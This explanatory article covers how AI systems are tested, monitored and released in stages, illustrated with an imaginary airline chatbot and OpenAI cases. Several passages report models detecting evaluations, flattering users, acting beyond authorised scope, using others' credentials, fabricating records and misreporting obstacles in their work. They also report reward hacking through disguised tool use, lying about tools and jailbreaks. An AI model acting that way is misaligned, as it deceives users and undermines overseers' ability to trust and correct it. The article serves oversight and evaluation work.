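# Health checks for AI systems before and after release: what they test, how failures are sorted, and whether they catch problems

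## What a health check is and why it is repeated

A health check is a defined test or measurement that compares an AI system with an expected standard. Developers run health checks before releasing a system, and they or their customers repeat them afterwards because a system that passed every test can give bad answers months later. Health checks apply to chatbots, coding agents, and predictive models such as those that estimate a patient's risk of infection.

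The term "health check" comes from ordinary software, where a program sends a server a request every few seconds and expects a reply. *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a survey of people who build and run such systems, still groups health checks with uptime monitoring and error tracking as ways to confirm that a service is running. For an AI system, confirming this is not enough. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, describes "silent failures", in which the software stays available and returns well-formed responses while their accuracy, fairness or safety gets worse.

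Suppose an airline puts a customer-service chatbot on its website. The AI system includes the language model, the written instructions the model receives with every conversation, the policy documents from which the software fetches passages, the tool that looks up bookings, and the chat window. Before release, the team writes 500 questions with correct answers and runs the questions through the system. A grader, which is a second model instructed to label the first one's outputs, marks 470 answers as correct. That 94 percent becomes the baseline against which the team compares later results. After release, the team can also examine production traffic, which consists of the requests real users send and the responses they get. Monitoring means measuring the system while it is in use, either continuously or at intervals.

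A month later the team reruns the 500 questions and gets 466 correct answers, four fewer than before. Language models often produce different outputs from the same input, so the score moves a little even when nothing has changed. If errors fall independently at about this rate, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of up to seven or eight questions. An alert over a drop of four would very probably be a false alarm, meaning that nothing relevant was wrong. A fall to 440 would be much harder to explain by chance, and if a change to the system caused it, engineers would call it a regression.

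### How a system that passed its tests fails later

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that tests before release take place in controlled settings. Because no team can try every situation beforehand, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) treats monitoring as an extension of testing.

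Sometimes the users or the world change while the system stays the same. If a storm closes two airports, an airline chatbot that mostly handled baggage questions in testing may get thousands of messages from stranded passengers. This is called data drift, when the inputs no longer resemble those the developers used to build and test the system. If the airline instead shortens its refund window from 30 days to 14, customers ask the same questions, but the right answer has changed. Researchers call this concept drift, a change in the relation between the input and the correct answer. It is harder to detect because the incoming messages look normal. Only two of the 94 sources in the 2026 review cover monitoring for it.

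A new model can also introduce the failure. The airline may rent its model from a vendor that releases new versions on its own schedule. Suppose the candidate model, the new version under consideration, gets 480 of the 500 questions right, ten more than the old one. If 40 of the questions are about refunds, and the candidate gets 30 of those right where the old model got 38, the overall score has risen even though the model has got worse at refund questions, where wrong answers cost customers money.

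Failures can also come from the parts around the model. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current and a technician accepts it, so the repair is wrong even though no single part appears to have broken. Something similar might happen with the airline's chatbot if someone renamed a field in the booking database. The lookup tool would then return a blank, and the chatbot would treat the blank as "not refundable".

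Finally, a check may be repeated even when nothing has changed, because a single run can miss a rare fault. If a fault appears in one conversation out of 20,000, a run of 500 test questions that resemble real ones has about a 2.5 percent chance of exposing it. In a chatbot with 10,000 conversations a day, the fault will appear every other day on average.

Rao and colleagues worry that AI models, unlike ordinary software, may behave differently in a test than with customers. Researchers have found that some models can detect when they are being evaluated. If a model does behave differently in tests, adding more questions of the same kind will not help much, and the team needs evidence from actual use.

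### Where the practice comes from

The practice of monitoring software after release is older than modern AI. According to Rao and colleagues' short history, software developers were converging by 2008 on DevOps, which joins development to day-to-day operation and builds automated tests into the whole process. MLOps later applied these practices to machine learning. Firms have since proposed "LLMOps" for language models and "AgentOps" for agents.

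In medicine, regulators in the United States and the European Union require device makers to collect and report malfunctions and injuries after a product goes on sale, and diagnostic software can fall under the same rules. Reliability engineers use a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system, which Pan and colleagues want to apply to AI. The team records each failure, finds a cause, makes a repair, and then compares the failure rate before and after. Pan and colleagues insist on using a rate. Twelve complaints about the airline's chatbot are a much higher rate in 1,000 conversations than in a million, but published accounts of AI failures usually omit the total number of uses.

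### Six kinds of monitoring

Rao and colleagues wrote NIST report AI 800-4, published in March 2026, for the institute's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one with 33 federal experts, one with 26 experts from universities, companies and civil society, and one with 157 participants. Its staff also expanded a collection of papers from 23 to 87 by following citations and taking suggestions from participants. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements by theme, and the staff classified excerpts from the papers the same way.

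This produced six categories. The questions below are Rao and colleagues', slightly shortened, and the checks apply them to the imaginary airline.

| Category | Question | A check on the airline's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Rerun the 500 questions and compare the score with the 94 percent baseline |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service? | Measure the share of messages that get a reply within five seconds |
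| Human factors | Is it transparent to people and of high quality? | Read 200 conversations a week and count customers who mistook a suggestion for a confirmed booking |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Send messages that try to extract another passenger's booking, and count the successes |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to regulations and directives? | Search the stored conversations for card numbers that the airline may not keep |
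| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Compare, over a year, how often customers writing in different languages get refunds they are owed |

Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. The first two rows are far easier to put into practice than the last, and workshop participants were still asking how to define "impact". Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues see as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject.

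Rao and colleagues describe best practices, validated methods and common terminology as still "nascent". Participants did not know whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools. Public databases of AI incidents (failures that caused harm or came close to it) each use their own criteria. These accounts describe what practitioners find difficult, but they do not measure how often monitoring fails.

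Of the 78 sources in the 2026 review that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 offered no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and nine evaluated monitoring on a live system. Most of the 45 were vendors' websites, so the count may reflect marketing more than what engineers know privately. Even so, an airline shopping for a monitoring tool will mostly have to rely on the seller's claims.

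### From failure to action

Naveed and colleagues divide a monitoring team's work into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyze and respond. For a single failure, this process is a chain of five events. The failure starts, then leaves a measurable trace, called a signal, which raises an alert. Someone triages the alert, deciding how soon it needs attention and from whom, based largely on severity (how bad the consequences are or could be). Then someone acts, perhaps by correcting a document or by a rollback, which returns the live system to an earlier version.

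In the refund window example, the airline cuts the window to 14 days on Monday, but nobody updates the chatbot's document store, so the chatbot keeps quoting 30. The nightly run of 500 questions should catch the error, but it doesn't because nobody has updated the answer key either. The team is watching only the score, which stays at 94 percent, so it sees no sign of the failure.

Signs of the problem do appear elsewhere, when passengers write in to complain that the airline has refused their claims. If those letters go to a department that never talks to the chatbot team, no alert is raised. If there is an alert, it may arrive on the same day as sixty others, and engineers who have chased too many false alarms stop reading carefully. An engineer who does notice it may find that the legal department owns the policy text and that nobody on duty has the authority to switch off refund answers.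 In each case, the passenger is left with a promise that the airline won't honour. Something similar happened in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Pan and colleagues cite. A tribunal held the airline liable after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares.

Improving the detector alone may help less than expected. Suppose that each of the four steps that follow the start of a failure (signal, alert, triage and action) works 90 percent of the time. If the steps fail independently, all four work in about 66 percent of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and about a third of failures get through. Raising the alert step alone to 99 percent brings the total to only 72 percent. Independence is a strong assumption, since an understaffed team will tend to botch triage and action in the same week. If the steps always failed together, all four would work 90 percent of the time at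 the original rates.

The later steps seem to be the weak ones. In the systems that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, software does most of the detecting and alerting, while people still do much of the investigating. The two most common difficulties were locating the cause of a fault among interdependent components (31 sources) and unclear ownership or missing skills (30 sources). One participant in the NIST workshops said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

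Some organisations lack even the early links in the chain. In the 2025 survey, 23 percent of respondents did not monitor their systems in production. Roughly half of them had run into problems after release, compared with about three quarters of those who did monitor. Teams with fragile systems may be more likely to monitor, or teams that do not monitor may miss much of what goes wrong. The survey cannot separate the two explanations, though the second is what one would expect from the chain.

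### When to check

Detection lag is the time between the start of a failure and the moment someone able to act recognises it. It depends first on when someone checks. Suppose 200 people a day ask the airline's chatbot about refunds and, from some random moment, all of them get a wrong answer. If a weekly check can detect the fault, the lag averages three and a half days, which means 700 wrong answers on average and up to 1,400. A nightly check cuts the average to 100 wrong answers.

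Running checks more often costs more and produces more false alarms. A check with a one percent chance of a false alarm per run will produce about one every two years if it runs weekly, and nearly four a year if it runs nightly. A team running fifty such checks nightly would get a false alarm about every other day.

A team can check after every change instead of on a fixed schedule. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence about a system expires when its model, documents or tools change, so the team should record each change and retest whatever it affects. This works well for failures caused by the airline's own changes, but it doesn't catch failures caused by a storm or by a vendor that alters the model without notice.

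Continuous checks examine each message as it passes. They suit faults that software can recognise immediately, such as a card number in a reply. But it may take weeks to learn whether an answer about a refund was right, because the airline has to settle the claim first, and more computing can't speed that up. Naveed and colleagues therefore do not rank continuous monitoring above scheduled monitoring. They write that the choice depends on how late the evidence arrives, how severe the failure would be, what the check costs and how much human judgement it needs.

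For the airline, this suggests running a card-number filter on every message, asking the 500 questions every night and again before any change goes live, and having staff read conversations every week. There is still no agreed way to set a timetable from a system's risks. Participants in the NIST workshops asked how often checks should run, whether events or the calendar should trigger them, and even "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Rao and colleagues list these among the questions the field has not settled.

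## Tests and gradual release of a new version

When the airline's vendor offers a new model, the airline can run a series of checks on it before releasing it to every passenger. The steps usually go from the least expensive and risky to the most, though teams often skip or reorder them. A fixed test comes early because it takes a few minutes of computing and cannot hurt a customer. A full rollout comes last because it reaches everybody.

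Much of what outsiders know about how a large developer tests and releases a new version comes from a failed update. In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that the update had passed. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, considers those checks standard practice in the industry.

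### Checks before users get the new version

The airline's 500 questions are a fixed test set, so the team can decide in advance that a score under 455 blocks the candidate. That threshold is about two standard deviations below the baseline of 470, and chance alone would rarely produce a score that low. A rule for each topic is harder to set. If the questions fall into twelve topics and a drop of two standard deviations in any one blocks release, a candidate as good as the old model has roughly a one in four chance of failing at least one topic. It therefore makes sense to rerun a failed topic with more questions before rejecting the model.

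OpenAI's fixed tests in 2025 covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Such tests miss problems that nobody wrote a question about. They can also mislead when a model recognises that it is in a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a case in which models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, so the test understated how well they behaved. The models that scored better in the test still tended to do better in real use. This suggests that a fixed test is more useful for comparing a candidate with its predecessor than for estimating how often either will misbehave.

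In a spot check, experts talk to the candidate model without a script. OpenAI's staff call these "vibe checks". Their testers are experienced model designers who know the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The testers give an opinion of the model, and in early 2025 OpenAI had no rule for when an opinion should stop a launch.

Spot checks are even less likely than the 500 questions to expose a rare fault, because an expert has time for fewer conversations. Experts are also unusual users. Lambert suspects that people at leading laboratories overlook some problems because they work with carefully written prompts or special model versions. ChatGPT's memory feature, which carries facts about a user from one conversation to the next, makes ordinary use even harder to reproduce, since a tester would need to imitate many people with long histories.

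Safety evaluations test how a model responds to dangerous requests and high-stakes conversations, such as a question about suicide. In 2025, these tests could block a launch at OpenAI, but they dealt mostly with malicious users. The company also measured hallucinations (made-up facts) and deception, mainly to track progress over time. A bad score on either would not normally have stopped a release.

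OpenAI also tests whether its most powerful models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. The result is often a delayed or limited release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company's tests could not rule out that its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. It released the model in September but at first limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers.

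Red teaming means attacking the system on purpose. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran the jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules) from earlier rounds of testing, then let automated attackers look for new ones. An attack that works reliably, does serious damage and has no quick fix is a good reason to block a release, though developers usually try to repair the weakness first. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes an example from OpenAI's safety report on two November 2026 models. The models resisted jailbreaks less well than before, so OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse.

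A red team can report only on the attacks it thought to try. It will also learn little about how an airline's chatbot treats a passenger who means no harm and just wants to hear that a refund is coming.

### Checks with real users and real messages

In shadow running, the software copies each passenger's message to the candidate, but passengers see only the old version's replies. The team gets real, current messages, including the misspelled and confused ones that its 500 questions lack, and can measure crashes and delays without risk to anyone. It can also compare the two versions' answers. Suppose staff read 200 pairs in which exactly one version was right, and the candidate was wrong in 120. If the versions were equally good, the expected number would be 100, with a standard deviation of about seven, so 120 is a strong reason to delay the release.

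The airline has to disconnect the candidate from any tool that changes something, or the candidate might cancel a booking that the live version has already cancelled. Shadow running is also a weak test of longer conversations, because from the second message on, the passenger is replying to what the old version wrote. Replaying stored conversations through the candidate has a similar weakness.

To learn how people respond to the candidate, a team has to let some of them use it. In an A/B test, software assigns users at random to the old or the new version, and the team compares the results. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers users prefer, and usage patterns. Clearly worse results for the new version would count against a release.

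These metrics fail when users like something that is bad for them. Suppose that 5 percent of the airline's conversations are disputes over refunds, and the candidate tells all of these passengers that they have a strong case, whether or not they do. Approval rises from 50 to 85 percent in the disputes and from 80 to 81 percent in all other conversations. This raises overall approval from 78.5 to 81.2 percent, and nearly two thirds of the gain comes from misleading answers. Those with weak cases find out weeks later, when the airline rejects their claims. A larger A/B test would measure approval more precisely but would not reveal this harm.

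A canary release, named after the birds that miners carried to detect gas, also gives the new version to a small share of users, in this case to find faults before they reach everyone. The team watches error rates, delays and complaints, and the software returns all users to the old version if these reach limits set beforehand. Rare faults are more likely to appear when the share is larger. If 1 percent of the airline's 10,000 daily conversations go to the new version, it handles 700 a week, and a fault that occurs once in a thousand conversations has about an even chance of appearing in that week. At 10 percent the fault is almost certain to appear, but the team could still miss it.

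After the canary stage, the team raises the new version's share of traffic in steps, perhaps to 10, 50 and then 100 percent. Each pause between steps should be at least as long as it takes to discover an error. If an airline needs three weeks to learn that a refund answer was wrong, a two-day rollout will end long before the first error is found.

A developer can also release a model to one type of customer at a time. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that organisations OpenAI had selected for a security programme got the model first, and that paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow within days. This order limits misuse while the model is new. It is less useful for finding everyday faults, because the selected organisations are unlikely to use the model as a student or a lonely person would.

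If tests and gradual release fail to prevent a problem, the team can roll back to the old version. This works only if they have kept that version working, along with its instructions and documents. Rollback stops new bad answers but doesn't correct the ones already given. If the chatbot has promised 300 refunds that the airline does not owe, someone still has to find those passengers and write to them.

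### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI writes that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples that users reported at the time. In one, the chatbot supported a user's decision to stop taking medication. In another, it praised a business idea that was plainly a joke.

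The sycophancy came from how OpenAI had trained the model. In the last phase of training, a model writes responses, software scores them using several reward signals, and the training process makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also made changes to memory and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

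The combined model then went through the release checks. The fixed tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI researchers were working on related problems and the company's Model Spec discouraged the behaviour. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, mostly in its tone and style, but nobody in the hands-on testing explicitly flagged sycophancy.

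OpenAI's managers therefore had to weigh good scores against a vague unease, and they launched. Lambert finds this easy to understand. He estimates that such a release involves hundreds of measurements, and he thinks that people who see so many begin to assume they cover everything that matters.

However, the A/B test was not fully independent of the model's training. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then used the same kind of rating as part of the A/B test. A model that had learned to win users' approval was therefore likely to do well. The experts were the only people in the process who judged the model by a different standard.

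The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and reached all users on Friday. OpenAI spent the next two days watching early usage and feedback, and by Sunday the company knew something was wrong. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. The full rollback started on Monday, 28 April, and took about 24 hours because the engineers wanted to avoid new faults.

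A detection lag of about three days is fairly short, but OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, and the rollout had taken only two days. If OpenAI had held the update at 10 percent of users over the weekend, about a tenth as many people would have received it. That assumes the company would have noticed the problem just as fast, which is doubtful, because a public backlash accompanied the rollback and a tenth of the users would have made fewer complaints. The earlier A/B test had already exposed real users to the same model without raising an alarm.

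OpenAI's promises afterwards went to the points where the process had failed:

- The company would add tests for sycophancy to the release process and improve its fixed tests and A/B tests generally.
- Hallucination, deception, reliability and personality could now block a launch, even on the basis of qualitative evidence and even when the A/B test looked good.
- Spot checks would carry more weight in the final decision.
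- Some updates would go first to volunteers, who would give direct feedback in an "alpha" phase.
- OpenAI would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations. It had not announced this one beforehand because it expected users to notice little.

### What OpenAI's release process looks like now

Three months later, Georgetown Law pointed out that OpenAI had published only summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification. More evidence has since become available in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the flagship model in September. It covers hallucinations, conversations with simulated users about mental health, and several forms of deception, including a test in which the model has to work with a broken search tool. It also includes behavioural tests by two outside bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo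 Research.

At least some smaller updates now get similar treatment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a separate safety report for an October update to two other models, also has sections on mental health, hallucinations and deception. In April 2025, OpenAI might have released such an update with only a few lines of release notes.

Sycophancy itself is harder to track. No heading in the GPT-6 Astra report's chapters on safety, health and alignment (whether a model acts as people intend) mentions it, and there is no section on whether the model flatters people more than its predecessor did. The mental health tests may cover part of it. OpenAI promised to run such tests, but not to publish them.

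OpenAI has also added methods that do not depend on a fixed list of questions. Its "auditor agents" are AI systems that look for misbehaviour in other models. They have a large amount of computing power and can change the task after each attempt. They have caught models using other people's credentials to finish a job and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. When an auditor exposes a gap in the fixed tests, OpenAI's researchers confirm the finding and write a new fixed test for it. This is a sensible answer to the problem of April 2025, when nobody was measuring the behaviour that went wrong. It depends on the auditors recognising bad behaviour when they find it, which is harder with flattery than with stolen credentials.

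### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*, the model failed to meet the company's safety and alignment standards in internal tests. OpenAI had meant to put it into ChatGPT and into Codex, its coding agent.

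In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did not stay reliably within the scope of what users had authorised and did not communicate well enough about the work it had done. It had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets difficult, and Jain described a trade-off between these qualities. For example, a coding agent repairing a program may find that it lacks permission to open a file. A lazy agent stops too early, while a very persistent one may look for a way around the restriction. If the persistent agent's report leaves that out, the user has no reason to check.

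The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, gave more detail, which other outlets repeated. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued with a task without asking permission or relied on outside tools when this was unsafe. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two unnamed safety evaluations. OpenAI seems to have used the released model as a baseline, as the airline does with its 470 correct answers, and treated a worse result as grounds for stopping the release.

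OpenAI handled this model much better than GPT-4o. It had tests for the behaviour that turned out to matter, and it withheld the model from the public because of a bad result on them, even though the model had improved in other ways. In early 2025 the company used its deception tests mainly to track progress, so its promise to let such results block a launch seems to have had some effect.

One case is limited evidence, and OpenAI has not published the scores or the threshold. Holding back was also relatively easy at the time, since GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for less than a month and OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny after its agents had broken into another company's systems that summer. Because this model scored badly, we cannot tell whether OpenAI would now stop a model that scored well but made its testers uneasy, which was the difficult decision in April 2025.

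On 17 November, about seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) presents as the successor to the scrapped update. The safety report, as thezvi quotes it, rates the model as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. That is close to one of the two faults for which OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1. The omissions may be milder or rarer than they were in GPT-6.1, but the quoted comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so it does not show whether they are.

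The same report found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra could detect when it was being tested, so thezvi doubts that similar scores mean similar behaviour and thinks OpenAI may be losing ground. The earlier finding that test-aware models sometimes do better in real use suggests that tests could make behaviour look either better or worse than it is. In both cases, the scores are a weaker guide to real behaviour than they were for a less test-aware model.

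### Who may block a release

Georgetown Law asked who had authorised the GPT-4o update and what the approval process was. In its account, OpenAI says only that "we" decided to launch. Its promise to approve model behaviour explicitly before each launch does not name a person or team either. Jain's role in explaining the GPT-6.1 decision suggests that the safety staff strongly influenced it, but the statements CBS News and Reuters carried do not identify who made the final choice.

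There is a reasonable case for basing launch decisions on test scores rather than testers' impressions. Lambert points out that new models often feel strange, and that testers find it hard to tell a real fault from their own expectations. Other people can check a score and repeat the test, but an impression is hard to dispute. If every odd impression could stop a launch, users would wait longer for real improvements, including safety fixes.

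The more experts who can veto a release, the more good candidates they will block by mistake. Suppose five experts try each candidate, and each objects to half of the bad candidates and one in ten of the good ones. If the experts judge independently and one objection blocks a release, the company stops 97 percent of the bad candidates but also 41 percent of the good ones. If two experts have to object, it stops 81 percent of the bad ones and only 8 percent of the good ones. Experts who work together will tend to overlook the same things, so in practice they would stop fewer of the bad candidates under either rule.

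An objection could also delay the release for a new test instead of blocking it. With GPT-4o, OpenAI could have written 200 conversations in which a user announces a bad decision, run them through the old and new versions, and counted how often each version praised the decision. Georgetown Law lists public datasets for measuring sycophancy, so the team could have built on existing data. The test would probably have taken days, and a clear result would have given managers a number to weigh against the A/B test results.

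Testers have to know what to test. The experts in April 2025 complained about tone and style, and a test of tone might have missed the model's validation of bad decisions. When testers cannot say what is bothering them, the best option is probably to have more people read complete conversations from the A/B test, especially those that users rated highly. OpenAI decided to launch because of high ratings, and someone reading the highly rated conversations would have found the flattery.

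Who rules on the objection also matters, because a product manager with a launch date to meet has a reason to prefer the good scores. The airline could let someone outside the product team hold any release for a week in response to a written objection, and require whoever overrules that person to sign the decision and give reasons. A week's delay does little harm, because passengers can still use the old chatbot.

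## Replaying past conversations through an unreleased model

A fixed test covers only the questions somebody thought to write, and an A/B test finds faults by exposing users to them. In June 2026 OpenAI published a check that partly avoids both problems. The company takes past conversations with the current model and has the candidate write the next reply, which no user sees. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call this deployment simulation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It works much like shadow running, but with stored conversations instead of live ones. Before release, OpenAI also records how often it expects the new model to misbehave in each of about twenty ways, and after release it counts how often the model does.

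### From stored conversations to a forecast

Suppose OpenAI plans to replace model Y with candidate X. The process has five steps:

1. Software picks user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. It removes identifying details, keeps each conversation up to the chosen message, and discards the rest, including Y's reply.
2. X writes a new reply to that message, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
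3. An automated auditor reads the new replies and looks for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. For each kind of misbehaviour, including any the auditor has just found, the team fixes a grader's instructions and counts the share of replies that the grader flags.
5. If OpenAI releases X, the team runs the same graders on X's real conversations and compares the results with the forecast.

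For a category of misbehaviour c, the predicted rate r_c(X→Y) is the share of replies that show c when model X continues conversations that users had with model Y. The realised rate r_c(X) is the share of X's replies that show c after X is released.

For example, when GPT-5.4 continued conversations from GPT-5.2, graders flagged 25.1 replies per 100,000 for hateful content. After release the rate was 39.0, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 1.6. The forecast was still a useful warning because it was higher than GPT-5.2's rate of 17.8.

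### How the forecasts compared with real use

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, drawn from four successive models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), all in versions that reason before they answer. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its forecasts in 20 categories before looking at the results. Eleven cover forbidden or harmful content, such as help with violent crime. Most of the other nine cover forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished work.

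The team compared replay with a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI already used in launch decisions. These prompts are real messages that had made earlier models misbehave, and they cover nine of the content categories. Over three model changes, the real rate in these categories rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92 percent), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54 percent). Across all tracked categories, replay correctly predicted the direction of 84 percent of such changes.

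The difficult prompts can mislead because they overrepresent the mistakes of older models. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the failure rate on difficult prompts about violent crime rose from 2.1 to 2.9 percent, but in real use such failures fell from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000, as replay had predicted.

However, three of the six misses for the difficult prompts were in one category, extremism, where no model failed on any prompt and the test therefore predicted no change. Without extremism, replay scores nine out of ten and the difficult prompts score seven out of ten. Replay still looks better, but ten cases are too few to say by how much.

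Replay also estimates how often a behaviour will occur, which a set of deliberately hard prompts cannot do directly. Across 60 combinations of category and model, predicted and realised rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which suits rates ranging from about one to several hundred per 100,000. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's summary of the research, gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7.

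A correlation of 0.91 is limited evidence that replay forecasts well. Invented facts are always far more common than extremist propaganda, so simply assuming that the old model's rates will stay the same can also produce a high correlation. Williams and colleagues compared replay with this no-change forecast for GPT-5.4 and found no overall advantage (p = 0.66). Replay was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse.

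The rate at which the model lied about its tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000, close to the 198 that replay had predicted. Replay also predicted that the rate of invented facts would fall from 268 to 127, but it rose to 322. In the team's scoring, the gain from the first category and the loss from the second almost cancelled out.

Replay beat the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine steadier ones. A no-change forecast is bound to do badly on categories selected because they changed, and nobody knows before release which categories those will be. The better argument for replay is that a no-change forecast can never predict a rise.

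OpenAI's summary describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as preregistered, meaning that the team filed them publicly in advance, but the team filed only the first set before the release, on 6 March 2026. It then improved its software and filed a second set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. It later corrected two errors in the figures for the rival forecasts, and each correction made replay look worse. After the corrections, replay's advantage over difficult prompts in predicting exact rates was only just statistically significant, and Williams and colleagues no longer treat that result as confirmed.

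### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 had a habit of using its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and classes it as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn a good score in training without doing what its developers wanted. The arithmetic may well have been right, but a user who believes the model looked something up may trust the answer more than they should.

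Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI found in ChatGPT conversations with these models. The team later ran the automated audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have known about it before the actual release. This is encouraging, but the researchers call it limited evidence because the behaviour was common and they already knew it existed.

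The study's worst forecast was of how often GPT-5.4 would do the same thing. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast implied a fall of about 85% from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate more than tripled.

A forecast like this can fail because the test environment differs from the real product, or because users have different conversations with the new model than they had with the old one. To separate the two, the team ran another replay after the release, in which GPT-5.4 continued its own users' conversations. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

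r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

In the first ratio on the right, only the conversations differ. In the second, the model and the kind of conversation stay the same, so any gap comes from the environment. The two errors can partly cancel. If the change in conversations doubles the forecast and the environment cuts it to a third, the forecast is only 1.5 times too low.

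Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment alone made the calculator hacking forecast at least eight times too low (21 divided by 2.5). Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, which they have since fixed.

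Changes in conversations also affect the rate. In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this. The team concluded that it should probably have sampled only the most recent conversations.

Before release, a developer has no conversations from the new model to replay, but it can test the replay environment on the old model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, a safety report from July 2026, describes this check. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 continue its own past conversations and compared the resulting rates of unwanted behaviour with the real ones. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for deception and similar behaviour.

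OpenAI then compared the simulated rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, with GPT-5.5's simulated rates instead of its real ones. If the simulation misses half of the cases for both models, the ratio between them is still correct. The replay predicted a 40 percent rise in forbidden sexual content, from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of replies. OpenAI judged the absolute rate low enough and released the model.

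### What it means to find nothing

OpenAI saw no calculator hacking in the conversations replayed through GPT-5.6 Sol. This result is more reassuring if the graders read many replies.

If a fault occurs at rate p, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives a p of about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If 100,000 replies contain no cases, the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval for the rate is about 3 per 100,000. If the true rate were higher, a sample of that size would contain at least one case more than 95 percent of the time.

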